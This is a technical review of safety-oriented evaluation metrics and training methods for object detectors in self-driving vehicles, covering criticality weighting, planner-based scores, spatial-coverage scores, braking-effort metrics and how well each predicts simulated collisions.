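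The model also doesn't include the type of object or the severity of the collision. A child and a traffic cone with the same position and motion have the same criticality. So do a collision at 10 km/h and one at 80 km/h if the time to collision and the distance between the vehicles are the same. A developer therefore can't use k as the harm of a miss when calculating the threshold at which a vehicle should respond. The EPSM score of Gamerdinger and colleagues does include severity.

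### Following a car at the same speed

When two vehicles have the same velocity, their relative velocity is zero, so the time to the closest point is undefined. The model then sets k_r and k_t to 0, so the criticality depends only on distance. Zero is the least cautious value possible, although Ceccarelli and Montecchi describe their fallback values as conservative.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 28 metres behind another car on a motorway, with both travelling at 100 km/h. With the limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, the car ahead has a criticality of 0.129, the same as car B. If the car ahead brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the ego vehicle's detector has missed it, the ego vehicle will hit it in less than three seconds.

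A small change in speed can greatly change this score. If the car ahead is slower by 0.1 metres per second, it is approaching in a straight line, so k_r is 1 and its criticality rises from 0.129 to 1, even though the collision would be 280 seconds away. If it is faster by the same amount, its criticality stays at 0.129. A detector can easily misjudge velocity by 0.1 metres per second, and such errors can change k′ almost at random for the cars that a vehicle most often follows.

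Simpler measures have the same weakness. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues point out in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (2025) that the time to collision is infinite for a car only a few metres ahead moving at the same speed as the self-driving vehicle, so a measure based on it treats that car as irrelevant. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's distance score avoids this at short range because it gives a car 5 metres ahead a criticality of at least 0.97, whatever its speed.

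Gamerdinger and colleagues also tested how well such measures recognise danger, using the 159 simulated crashes from their work on EPSM. They measured the share of frames in which each measure marked the other vehicle as critical. A time-to-collision limit of 1 second marked it in 17% of frames, and a limit of 4 seconds marked it in 35%. A measure based on the ego vehicle's braking distance reached 58%. Marking the vehicle when it met either the 4-second limit or the braking-distance criterion raised the share to 64%.

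These results support combining time with distance, as the criticality model does, but the study didn't test that model. Every scenario ended in a crash, and the study checked only whether each measure marked the other vehicle involved, so a measure that marked every object as critical would have scored 100%. Time-to-accident, one of the best-performing measures, marked that vehicle in 98% of frames. Its formula uses speeds but not distance, so how far away an object is doesn't affect the result.

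### When a wrong estimate hides a miss

Safety-weighted recall has a separate problem in its top line, which uses the detector's own estimate of criticality, k′. Suppose two cars have true criticalities of 0.5 and 0.4. The detector finds the first but overrates it at 0.9, and it misses the second. Its safety-weighted recall is

0.9 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 1

which is a perfect score despite the miss. With the true criticality in the top line, the result would be 0.56.

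An ordinary velocity error can make a detector substantially overrate an object's criticality. A car 21 metres away and slowly receding has a criticality of about 0.5. If the detector wrongly estimates that the car is approaching at 2.6 metres per second and will pass 10 metres away, the estimated criticality is 0.9.

Missing velocities can have an even larger effect. When the detector gives no velocity for an object, the model sets k_r and k_t to 1, which makes k′ equal to 1. If a detector finds only car B and gives no velocity for it, its safety-weighted recall is 1 / 1.129, or 0.886, the same as if it had found only car A.

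Overrating lowers weighted precision, to 0.56 in the example with two cars and to 0.13 for the detector without velocities. Critical average precision is therefore harder to inflate, because it uses both weighted precision and weighted recall. But someone who reads weighted recall alone as the safety score won't notice the miss. Underrating, in turn, can inflate weighted precision. If a detector rates a real car's criticality at 0.5 instead of 0.9 and also reports a nonexistent car with a criticality of 0.4, its weighted precision is 1 despite the false alarm.

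It makes sense to include the detector's estimates because the planner may not brake if the detector reports car A but wrongly estimates that it is driving away. The detector shouldn't get full credit in that case. A simple correction would count each found object at the lower of its true and estimated criticality. Underrating car A would still lower the score, but overrating one car could no longer make up for missing another. In the example with two cars, weighted recall would be 0.56.

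### A weighted average is still an average

Even with accurate criticalities, safety-weighted recall can hide one fatal miss among thousands of correct detections because it adds up all the objects in a test. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 labelled frames. If the average frame has a total criticality of 5, the total for the set is about 30,000. If a detector fails for two seconds to detect a car on a collision course, it misses the car in four labelled frames, which lowers weighted recall by only about 0.0001.

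Criticality has uses beyond averaging. Ceccarelli and Montecchi planned to train a detector to maximise critical average precision, and their *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) used criticality to filter the objects that a detector passes to the planner. A developer can also use it to decide which recorded misses to examine first. If a detector misses 10,000 cars in a test and 200 of them have a criticality above 0.9, an engineer can check all 200 to see whether the same car stayed undetected from one frame to the next. Many will be oncoming cars that passed safely, and the list will leave out the car 28 metres ahead travelling at the same speed.

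## Which other scores weigh errors by consequence, and do they predict collisions?

Besides criticality, researchers have weighted perception errors by the injuries a collision would cause, by how much an error changes the vehicle's planned path, by whether the predicted box covers the real object, and by how hard the vehicle would have to brake. The evidence that any of these scores predict collisions comes from two sets of simulations, one with 16 detectors and one with 12. It is encouraging but limited, and most of the scores have no such evidence.

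### A score set by the worst miss

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, combine accuracy, injury risk and detection delay in one score, S, which runs from 0 to 1. They first published it in 2020. For detection alone, the calculation starts from

S = (MODA + MODP) / 2

MODA = 1 − (misses + false alarms) / real objects

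where MODP is the average overlap between each correct box and its object. A false alarm costs as much as a miss at this stage. The consequences enter as factors between 0 and 1 that multiply the result.

One factor depends on the worst miss in each frame. To find that miss, the team predicts everyone's movements for slightly longer than the ego vehicle needs to stop, which takes about 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h with the braking assumed earlier. A missed object is safety-critical if it would come closer than a safe distance in that time. The team then estimates the impact speed and likely injury. The factor is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death.

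Volk and colleagues analyze a KITTI frame with nine objects, after raising the recorded speeds to create a collision course. The detector finds five objects and raises no false alarms, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.56. But one of the four missed objects is a cyclist whom the vehicle would probably kill, so the score S is 0. S would also be 0 if the detector missed three such cyclists, even though that would be worse.

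Another factor, which ordinary recall lacks, lowers S when the detector is slow to find an object that has come within the safe distance. The factor falls from 1 for a delay of 0.1 seconds to 0 for a delay equal to the braking time. If the vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop, a one-second delay gives a factor of about 0.53.

Volk and colleagues tested the score on three camera-based detectors. On KITTI, Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). They take this as a sign that Faster R-CNN handled the dangerous objects badly. In a simulated rural scene, the detector RRC had a recall of only 0.14 but a safety score of 0.79. The scene contained just two objects, and the one that all three detectors rarely found was too far away to matter.

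These results show that S behaves as designed. Volk and colleagues compared it only with other scores, so they have no crash data to support their verbal ratings, such as "good, low probability of minor injuries" for S values between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Zones in which the detector must find everything

Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, draw a boundary around the ego vehicle instead of giving each object a weight. Any object inside the zone is safety-critical. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, explain that the zone comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for working out which starting positions could end in a collision. In its usual worst-case form, the method calculates

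V(x) = max (ego vehicle's actions) min (other's actions) [smallest gap between them]

where x stands for the starting positions and speeds. The ego vehicle does its best to keep the gap open while the other road user does its worst. If V(x) is zero or less, the ego vehicle can't guarantee avoiding a collision, so x is inside the zone.

Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car at 100 km/h. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in about 48 metres. If the ego vehicle reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 78 metres. The zone therefore extends 30 metres ahead, and a car 28 metres ahead is inside it. That car's score under the criticality model was only 0.129.

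However, a zone has no gradations. If it ends 30 metres ahead, the perception system must not miss a car at 29 metres, but missing one at 31 metres doesn't count. Planning for the worst case also makes zones large. *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, a later paper by the same group, states that zones are typically larger than absolutely necessary, so the perception system has to attend to more objects. It proposes splitting them up by manoeuvre. Lyssenko and colleagues also describe shrinking a zone by assuming that the ego vehicle stays in its lane and using a map to limit where it can go.

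The argument for a zone is mathematical, since nothing outside it can force a collision if the assumed limits on braking and steering hold. The zone helps an engineer decide which misses to count, but it doesn't show how many crashes a detector will cause, because most missed cars inside it will never brake at 8 metres per second squared.

### How much an error changes the planned path

A more direct approach is to run a planner twice, once with the real objects and once with the detector's list, and compare the results. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, call their version the planning KL-divergence (PKL). Their planner is a neural network that gives a probability for each position the ego vehicle might occupy at each future moment. As Ceccarelli and Montecchi describe it, the predictions reach up to 4 seconds ahead.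 The formula is

PKL = Σ D( P(position | real objects) ‖ P(position | reported objects) )

where the sum runs over future moments. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

In a simple example, the vehicle has only two possible positions two seconds from now, before a crossing or beyond it. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the planner gives 90% probability to stopping before the crossing and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses her, the probabilities are reversed. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(9) + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector misses a parked car behind the vehicle, the probabilities stay the same and the divergence is 0. The planner's probabilities determine which objects matter, so no one has to choose limits for distance or time.

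But PKL also gives a score of 1.76 to the opposite mistake, in which the detector reports a pedestrian at an empty crossing and the planner switches from probably driving on to probably stopping. PKL measures how much the plan changed, regardless of whether the change would kill someone or delay the passenger.

The score also depends on what the planner has learned. Philion and colleagues trained theirs to imitate about 1.2 million recorded car trajectories from nuScenes, so it predicts typical driving, which isn't always the safest. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) adds that the planner isn't given the vehicle's route, so it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at an intersection.

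That study found that PKL and mAP agreed overall but differed in dense traffic, at intersections, at high speed, in rain, at night and when the ego vehicle was stationary. With the vehicle stationary, a detector called Noah had a much higher mAP than Megvii (0.62 against 0.49), but their PKLs were almost the same (0.14 and 0.13, where lower is better). This makes sense, since few errors can change the path of a waiting vehicle.

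A planner can also react badly to an error that barely changes PKL. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes another planner-based measure and reports that this measure caught serious errors that PKL missed. In one illustration, perception errors turned soft braking into a violent jolt, and the rate of change of acceleration went from −0.72 to −76.4 metres per second cubed.

Schreier and colleagues tested a measure related to PKL, though not PKL itself, against collisions. They measured the average distance between the path planned from real objects and the path planned from detections. Across their 16 detectors, this distance had a correlation of 0.770 with the number of collisions in simulated driving, compared with 0.903 for ordinary AP and 0.653 for a measure of the final position alone. The average distance may predict collisions less well than AP because, like PKL, it counts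 harmless changes of path along with dangerous ones. They advise against relying on planner-based measures alone.

In 2024, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared PKL with the criticality model by deliberately introducing errors and checking how each score responded, a technique called fault injection. It can show that a score ignores an obviously dangerous miss, but it relies on engineers' judgement of what is dangerous, so it doesn't replace a comparison with crashes.

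Researchers have since used PKL to evaluate other methods. In *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi used it to test whether filtering detected objects by criticality helps a planner. For six detectors, they removed low-confidence boxes as usual, then also removed boxes with low predicted criticality. They also considered keeping a low-confidence box if the object would be dangerous. They report that combining criticality with confidence brought the planned paths closer to those based on the real objects.

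However, the test of the first strategy is biased in its favour. Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared the best PKL across all pairs of thresholds with the best PKL for a confidence threshold alone. A criticality threshold of 0 removes nothing, so if the search includes it, two thresholds can never do worse than one on the same recordings. An improvement on new recordings would be better evidence, but it would still only show that the paths were closer to PKL's reference, which may or may not mean fewer collisions.

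### Whether the box covers the object

A detector can also find an object but make a dangerous error about its position. If it reports a truck 2 metres farther away than it is, the planner may brake too late, whereas if it reports the truck 2 metres too near, the vehicle only stops early. The nuScenes position error is the same in both cases.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, therefore score each detected object by what they call uncompromising spatial constraints (USC). The predicted box must cover the whole object as seen from the ego vehicle, and it must be no farther away. The score is

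USC = coverage × distance ratio

Coverage is the share of the object's outline in the vehicle's view that lies inside the predicted box. The distance ratio is the geometric mean of three ratios, one each for the object's nearest, leftmost and rightmost points. Each is the point's real distance divided by its predicted distance, or 1 if the predicted distance is shorter.

Suppose all three points of a truck are 10 metres away. A detector that puts them at 12.5 metres and covers 90% of the truck scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. One that puts them at 8 metres and covers the whole truck scores 1.

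Liao and colleagues average USC over objects and classes to get a score called mAUSC, and then average that with the nuScenes Detection Score:

NDS-USC = (NDS + mAUSC) / 2

For objects within 10 metres, the camera-based detector PGD had a higher mAP and NDS than FCOS3D but a lower mAUSC. It found more objects but placed its boxes less safely. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) again found that PGD had a lower mAUSC than its ordinary scores would suggest, as did BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar.

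USC stops rising once both conditions hold, so a huge box that starts at the ego vehicle's bumper and fills the view would score 1. USC also applies only to objects the detector has found. A missed pedestrian lowers the combined score, NDS-USC, only through mAP, so NDS-USC weighs badly placed boxes by consequence but not missed objects.

Unlike the other scores, USC has been compared with collision rates. Liao and colleagues tested 12 camera-based detectors in a simulated car that had to drive itself to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed the driveway. The car braked fully whenever the detector reported an object within braking range. They ran each detector 100 times, varying the type of pedestrian, walking speed, timing and lighting. The correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS, 0.814 for mAUSC and 0.925 for NDS-USC.

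Twelve detectors is a small sample, and 11 of these were closely related. They were the published version of PGD and ten copies of it with some further training. The twelfth was the published version of FCOS3D. The results are therefore more informative about choosing between versions of one detector than about choosing between different designs, and the experiment included no lidar. The collision rates were also imprecise, because if the true rate were 20%, the rate measured over 100 runs would typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

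The scenario suits USC well. A car that brakes for any box within range will stop sooner if the box is too near, and USC never penalizes a box for being too near. Stopping early also does little harm in a car park. A motorway test with vehicles following behind might favour USC less.

### How hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express each error as the braking or steering it would demand. They measure misses and false alarms separately, which most of the other scores don't do. For a false alarm, the braking needed to avoid the nonexistent object is

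a = Δv² / [2 × (R − Δv × t)]

where Δv is the speed at which the vehicle is closing in, R is the distance and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a false stationary car 23 metres ahead demands 2.5 metres per second squared.

False Speed Reduction (FSR) is the average braking demand multiplied by how long the false alarm lasts. In one nuScenes recording, a falsely detected car stayed more than 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 metres per second squared, but the FSR reached 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h. A score that rates each frame separately would have missed most of this disruption.

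Despite its name, FSR is better understood as a penalty that grows the longer a false alarm persists, not the speed a vehicle would really lose. The recorded vehicle never brakes for the false object, so the braking demand can continue in every frame. Kaul and colleagues also average the demand only over frames that require braking, then multiply by the whole duration. A false alarm that lasts 10 seconds but demands 2 metres per second squared of braking for only one second has an FSR of 20 metres per second, although the vehicle would lose about 2. The highest value for a false car in nuScenes was 200 metres per second, or 720 km/h.

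For a missed object, the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the hardest braking the object would have required at any time while it was undetected. If a self-driving vehicle approaches a stationary car at 10 metres per second, the required braking is 2.5 metres per second squared at 23 metres, 5 at 13 metres and 10 at 8 metres. A detector that first reports the car at 23 metres gets an MDR of about 2.5, and one that first reports it at 8 metres gets 10, the highest value allowed. MDR therefore measures how late a detection comes. It also accounts for the object's acceleration, so failing to detect a car ahead that is moving at the same speed starts to count when that car brakes.

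Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) is the least sideways acceleration that would steer the vehicle clear:

LEA = 2d / T²

Here d is how much farther to the side the vehicle must move and T is the time left after the reaction time. Kaul and colleagues require 2.3 metres between the centres of two cars. If an object is directly ahead, LEA is 1.15 metres per second squared with two seconds left and 4.6 with one second left.

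They tested three pipelines, each a detector combined with tracking software. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar, and BEVFusion uses lidar and cameras. The table shows the results for cars in the nuScenes validation set. A track is one error followed from frame to frame.

| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm tracks | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Average FSR (m/s) | 1.66 | 0.99 | 1.37 |
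| Total FSR (m/s) | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |
| Missed-car tracks | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| Total MDR (m/s²) | 7,550 | 8,247 | 9,766 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

CenterPoint raised more false alarms than AB3DMOT but would have caused a third less needless braking, because AB3DMOT's false alarms lasted longer. Precision alone would not show this difference. BEVFusion had by far the least needless braking but the highest braking demand from misses.

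These results don't establish that BEVFusion is the smoothest and most dangerous of the three, because Kaul and colleagues ran them all with a detection threshold of 0.1, which they acknowledge gives each one a different balance between precision and recall. At that setting, AB3DMOT produced about 240 false cars per 20-second scene, too many for any vehicle to drive with. Raising the threshold on any detector would also produce fewer false alarms and more misses. A fair comparison would need each pipeline at the same recall, which Kaul and colleagues leave for future work.

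The rankings also changed on Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. BEVFusion again had the least needless braking for cars, but AB3DMOT had less than CenterPoint (5,315 versus 12,025 metres per second). It also had the highest braking demand from misses.

A larger problem is that the score excludes very few missed objects. Kaul and colleagues count an error only if the self-driving vehicle and the other vehicle could collide within five seconds, given limits on how they accelerate. Under those limits, each vehicle's possible positions after five seconds extend about 26 metres to either side, and the test doesn't use lanes or a map. It counts 98% of the misses, including cars on the opposite road.

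About 90% of the missed cars with a critical MDR (at least 4 metres per second squared) were outside the ego vehicle's path, with a median sideways distance of more than 20 metres. In one scene, MDR reached the maximum of 10 for a car in the ego vehicle's own lane and for two vehicles on the opposite road. LEA rated all three as safe, so neither measure distinguished the car in the lane from the other two.

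A stricter test, which follows one predicted path for each vehicle, keeps only 2% of the misses and cuts the number of critical misses for cars and trucks from 2,946 to 47. This test may leave out vehicles that could still turn into the ego vehicle's path, so the right number is probably between the two. The count can't yet serve as a measure of danger, because it changes by a factor of 60 depending on the test.

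This also weakens the claim that MDR captures risks that older measures don't. About a third of misses with an MDR above 3 had a time to collision of more than 4 seconds, which a simple time limit would treat as safe. Many of those cars may have been safe. With the stricter test, the correlation between MDR and the braking needed if both vehicles keep their speed rises from 0.30 to 0.68, so much of the apparent difference between the two measures seems to come from objects that only the looser test includes.

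Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for choosing which recorded errors to examine, and state that they "are not substitutes for closed-loop safety validation". A list of errors to examine can include many harmless cases and still be useful, provided the dangerous ones are on it.

### What the simulated collisions support

Besides their planner-based measures, Schreier and colleagues tested a version of AP that weights each object by one divided by its distance. It had the highest correlation with collisions of any score they report. This table combines their results with those for USC. The last column gives an approximate 95% range for each correlation, calculated with the standard formula from the number of detectors.

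| Study | Score | Detectors | Correlation with collisions | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreier and colleagues | Distance-weighted AP | 16 | 0.955 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| | NDS | 16 | 0.907 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| | AP | 16 | 0.903 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| | Path displacement | 16 | 0.770 | 0.44 to 0.92 |
| Liao and colleagues | NDS-USC | 12 | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.98 |
| | mAUSC | 12 | 0.814 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
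| | NDS | 12 | 0.806 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| | mAP | 12 | 0.699 | 0.21 to 0.91 |

The formula assumes unrelated detectors, but many of these were related, so the real uncertainty is larger. Schreier and colleagues used eight designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end, and nearly all the detectors in the USC test were versions of PGD. Two scores measured on the same detectors can differ even when their ranges overlap, but NDS-USC's lead over NDS is weak evidence because it rests on so few designs and one car park.

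Distance weighting is the simplest idea and has somewhat better support. Schreier and colleagues expected it to help because many collisions probably happen when the detector misses something directly in front of the vehicle. But the weighting lowered the detection score's correlation with their overall driving score, which also rewards completing the route. They explain that it favours defensive vehicles that complete less of the route. A developer who chose detectors by this score alone might therefore get fewer collisions but more needless stops.

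These correlations may also shrink in more varied tests. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) studied complete driving systems, rather than detectors, in several simulated towns and found that scores computed on recorded data matched driving results even less closely than in earlier work. Giving more weight to errors in situations where the system was uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in CARLA, the simulator Schreier and colleagues also used. The gain suggests that, whichever score a developer uses, errors in rare and difficult moments matter more than an average implies.

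The criticality model, the score of Volk and colleagues and the effort-based measures were not tested even in this way in the studies that introduced them. Gamerdinger and colleagues came a little closer with EPSM by computing it on simulated crashes, but they had no crash-free drives for comparison. The only evidence on PKL is indirect, from path displacement, and it is discouraging. Developers can use any of these scores to find errors worth examining, but they have no good reason yet to expect fewer crashes from a better score.

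In their 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues go much further and use the car-park correlations to estimate crashes at a real type of intersection. They consider automated vehicles that also receive data from roadside cameras and lidar, which improves a safety-oriented detection score by 7.5 points. Their formula for the yearly reduction in collisions is

reduction = 0.8 × (variation in collisions / variation in score) × gain in score

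The 0.8 is a correlation based on the USC test. The calculation uses 5 points for the variation in the score and √5.48, or 2.34, for the variation in collisions, because 5.48 collisions a year are expected without the roadside data. The estimated reduction is 2.81 collisions a year, which leaves 2.67.

But 2.34 is how much the yearly count varies by chance, and the formula should use the variation in collision rates between detectors. Counting over ten years makes the mistake easy to see. The expected number of collisions is 54.8 and its chance variation is 7.4, so the formula gives 8.9 fewer collisions in ten years, or 0.89 a year. The estimated benefit falls by two thirds although the detectors, intersection and traffic are the same. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate relies on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop simulation and long-term field studies.

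## How can a detector be made to catch more of the dangerous objects?

A developer can make a detector catch more of the dangerous objects by training it differently, having it report more or larger boxes near the vehicle, adding sensors, or combining several frames. Reporting more boxes usually causes more false alarms. Better training and extra sensors or frames can reduce both misses and false alarms, but extra sensors or frames help much less when they produce the same errors as the existing ones.

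### Counting misses more heavily in training

During training, a network adjusts its internal values to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The simplest safety-aware loss multiplies the penalty for missing an object by a weight w. A common loss for a candidate with score s is −ln(s) if the candidate is real and −ln(1 − s) if it isn't. If a fraction p of similar-looking candidates are real, the average weighted loss is

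−w × p × ln(s) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − s)

which is lowest when

s = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If the training loss weights real objects 99 times as heavily as false candidates (w = 99), a candidate with a 1% chance of being real gets a score of 0.5 instead of 0.01. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 then reports every candidate whose probability p of being real is at least 1/(1 + w), which is the same as the expected-cost threshold. If the network is flexible enough to minimize the weighted loss, weighting has the same effect as lowering the threshold and adds the same false alarms.

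Taylor and colleagues found this in practice for the model that estimates probabilities from their detector's outputs. They trained separate versions with different weights on misses, and the combined penalty for misses and false alarms was 0.997 to 1.001 times that of a single model with an adjusted threshold.

Weighting objects by danger during training can still help because a real detector has limited capacity. The network may then become worse at finding distant parked cars but better at finding nearby pedestrians, which changing the threshold cannot achieve.

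Training on more difficult images is another option, but the images have to resemble real conditions. DA-Detect, a method for adapting detectors to bad weather, raised mean average precision (mAP) from 23.4% to 42.3% on images with artificial fog. When Taylor and colleagues tested it on photographs of real fog, it scored 20.4%, while the comparison detector scored 21.4%.

### A critical area near the vehicle

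*Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) was an early attempt to make a detector account for danger. It modifies PIXOR, a lidar-based detector that divides the ground into squares 0.4 metres wide. For each square, PIXOR estimates the probability that a car is nearby, along with the car's position, heading and size.

Cheng keeps the main body of the trained network fixed and gives it two output stages, one for a critical area near the vehicle and one for everywhere else. In the prototype, the critical area extends 30 metres ahead and 15 metres to each side. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs about 30 metres to stop, given the braking assumed earlier and one second to react. Cheng notes that the size of the critical area can depend on the vehicle's braking.

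Cheng's method retrains only the output stage for the critical area. An ordinary loss reaches zero only when the output matches the human label exactly, but Cheng's reaches zero once the probability is on the correct side of the threshold and the position, heading and size are within fixed tolerances. A box that is already good enough therefore adds nothing to the loss, so training can focus on the cars the network still misses.

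A stricter version also calculates the range of outputs that would result if the values from the main body changed slightly, and applies the loss to that range. If this loss is zero for a training example, no change within the chosen limit can make the network miss the car.

The guarantee covers only the training data and small changes to it, so it doesn't extend to a car unlike any in the recordings. The experiment was also very limited. For some networks, the stricter loss for changes of up to 0.001 was already zero before any new training. This shows that those networks tolerated changes that small, but it doesn't show that the new loss made them find more cars.

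Cheng reports no miss or false-alarm rates, so it is unknown how many false alarms the method adds. The loss itself treats misses and false alarms equally, because a score 0.1 too low for a real car adds as much to it as a score 0.1 too high for an empty square. Cheng treats false alarms as a performance issue in automated driving, but says in a footnote that avoiding them is safety-critical in driver assistance because they can cause rear-end collisions. A driverless car that brakes for a false alarm on a motorway runs the same risk.

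### Training boxes to err on the near side

The training loss can also discourage the detector from placing objects too far away. In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used a loss that gave 20% of the weight to how much of the real object the predicted box covered, and 80% to an ordinary accuracy loss. They kept the accuracy loss because a detector trained only for safety might put boxes just in front of the vehicle and stop it from moving.

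On a small part of nuScenes, the resulting detector was about as accurate as one with ordinary training and had a much higher safety score. The higher score is weak evidence that the detector is safer, because the score and the training loss both reward covering the object.

In their 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues use a measure called ego-centric intersection-over-union (EC-IoU). Ordinary intersection-over-union (IoU) divides the area where the predicted and real boxes overlap by the total area they cover. EC-IoU gives more weight to the parts of the real object nearest the ego vehicle. The weight at each point is

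ω = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^a

where both distances start at the ego vehicle and a larger exponent a gives more weight to the near side. The score is

EC-IoU = W(overlap) / [W(real box) + area of predicted box − area of overlap]

where W is the weighted area, the sum of ω over a region. To keep training fast, they approximate W by multiplying the ordinary area by the geometric mean of the weights at the region's corners.

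Suppose a car 4 metres long is straight ahead, with its centre 10 metres away. Ignoring its width and calculating the weighted lengths exactly gives these scores.

| Predicted box | IoU | EC-IoU, a = 2 | EC-IoU, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right length, 1 m too near | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Right length, 1 m too far | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Covers the car and 4 m of road in front of it | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

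The box that is too far away scores lower than the one that is too near, although they get the same score under ordinary IoU. The oversized box also scores poorly, but it would get a perfect score under USC, the group's earlier spatial score.

Liao and colleagues tested the loss on two camera-based detectors, PGD and PETR. They trained each on nuScenes for 12 rounds, then for six more with either the original loss or EC-IoU. With a = 4, PGD's mAP rose from 46.9% to 47.6%, and its NDS-USC, which combines the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) with USC, rose from 64.2% to 65.4%. PETR's NDS rose from 52.1% to 52.5%, and its NDS-USC from 64.1% to 64.8%.

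Both the ordinary and the safety-oriented scores improved, but only slightly. Each result is an average of three runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed or how many false alarms occurred. The higher mAP for PGD suggests that EC-IoU didn't reduce PGD's precision overall, although precision could have fallen at the threshold a vehicle would use.

EC-IoU mainly moves boxes that the detector already produces. A better position can turn a miss into a correct detection, because nuScenes requires the centre of the predicted box to be close to the centre of the true one. But the loss does not directly help the detector find a pedestrian for whom it produces no box.

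### Fewer collisions in SparseDrive's planned paths

The same group added EC-IoU to SparseDrive, an end-to-end system that learns to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path in one network. Because SparseDrive trains these parts together, a change in the detection loss can affect the planned path. This table shows the averages of ten training runs for each version.

| Detection loss | Planned collisions | NDS | EC-IoU | Average distance from the human driver's path |
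|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.111% | 52.43% | 42.46% | 0.59 m |
| With EC-IoU, a = 2 | 0.086% | 51.68% | 43.15% | 0.60 m |
| With EC-IoU, a = 4 | 0.078% | 51.46% | 43.25% | 0.60 m |

The collision rate fell by 30% while NDS, the standard detection score, fell by about one percentage point. A developer who chose among the three versions by NDS would have picked the one with the most planned collisions.

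However, the test was open-loop, although Liao and colleagues don't use the term. They evaluated the planned paths on nuScenes recordings, and no vehicle drove those paths. They counted a collision when a planned path ran into an object in the recording. The other drivers can't react to the new path. Every plan also starts from a position that a human driver reached safely, so small errors can't build up and put the vehicle in danger.

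The counts are also very small. If each of the roughly 6,000 labelled frames in the validation set produces one plan, the rates correspond to about 7 colliding plans per run with the original loss and 5 with EC-IoU. Repeating the training ten times reduces the effect of chance, but every run is tested on the same few difficult scenes. The result justifies a closed-loop test, but it doesn't show that a real vehicle would have 30% fewer crashes, or how often it would brake unnecessarily.

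### Lower thresholds and larger boxes

A developer who can't retrain the detector can still, for example, lower its detection threshold only where a miss would be dangerous, such as along the vehicle's path. This avoids most of the false alarms that lowering the threshold everywhere would cause, but the rest would occur where the vehicle might brake.

At night, the thresholds that Taylor and colleagues needed to keep misses within 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. If the vehicle's path fills 5% of the image and false alarms are spread evenly, lowering the threshold only along the path would still leave about 2 to 6 false alarms there per image. A vehicle with a camera-based detector this poor needs another sensor or has to drive more slowly.

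Another option is to enlarge the boxes. Detectors often produce several overlapping boxes for one car, and the standard procedure keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the others. Cheng instead replaces them with one box large enough to contain them all, because nobody can tell on the road which of them is right. On KITTI, this could combine up to 20 boxes for one car and make the result 60% wider and 30% longer than the original.

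A car 1.8 metres wide would then take up 2.9 metres. Precision may not change, because the method adds no false objects, but the method does mark free road as occupied. If every parked car in a narrow street extends half a metre farther into the road, the planner may find no path through.

Cheng also calculates how much margin a given tolerance requires. If the detector can misplace an object's centre by 20 centimetres both forwards and sideways, the margin must be at least √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28 metres, plus more for errors in size and heading. If the planner leaves less room than that, the vehicle can hit another car even when the detector's error is within the tolerance.

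### Calibrating misses and margins with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control can limit the average share of missed objects. It can also limit other losses, such as the share of an object left outside its box. The developer calibrates the setting on labelled images plus one imaginary image, which stands for the next image the vehicle will record and is assigned the worst possible loss.

Suppose the developer could include that next image and its true loss in the calibration. The resulting setting would keep the average loss over all the images within the limit. If every image is equally likely to be the new one, the new image's expected loss equals that average. Because the developer doesn't know the true loss, they assume the largest possible loss, which can only make the setting more permissive and the expected loss lower.

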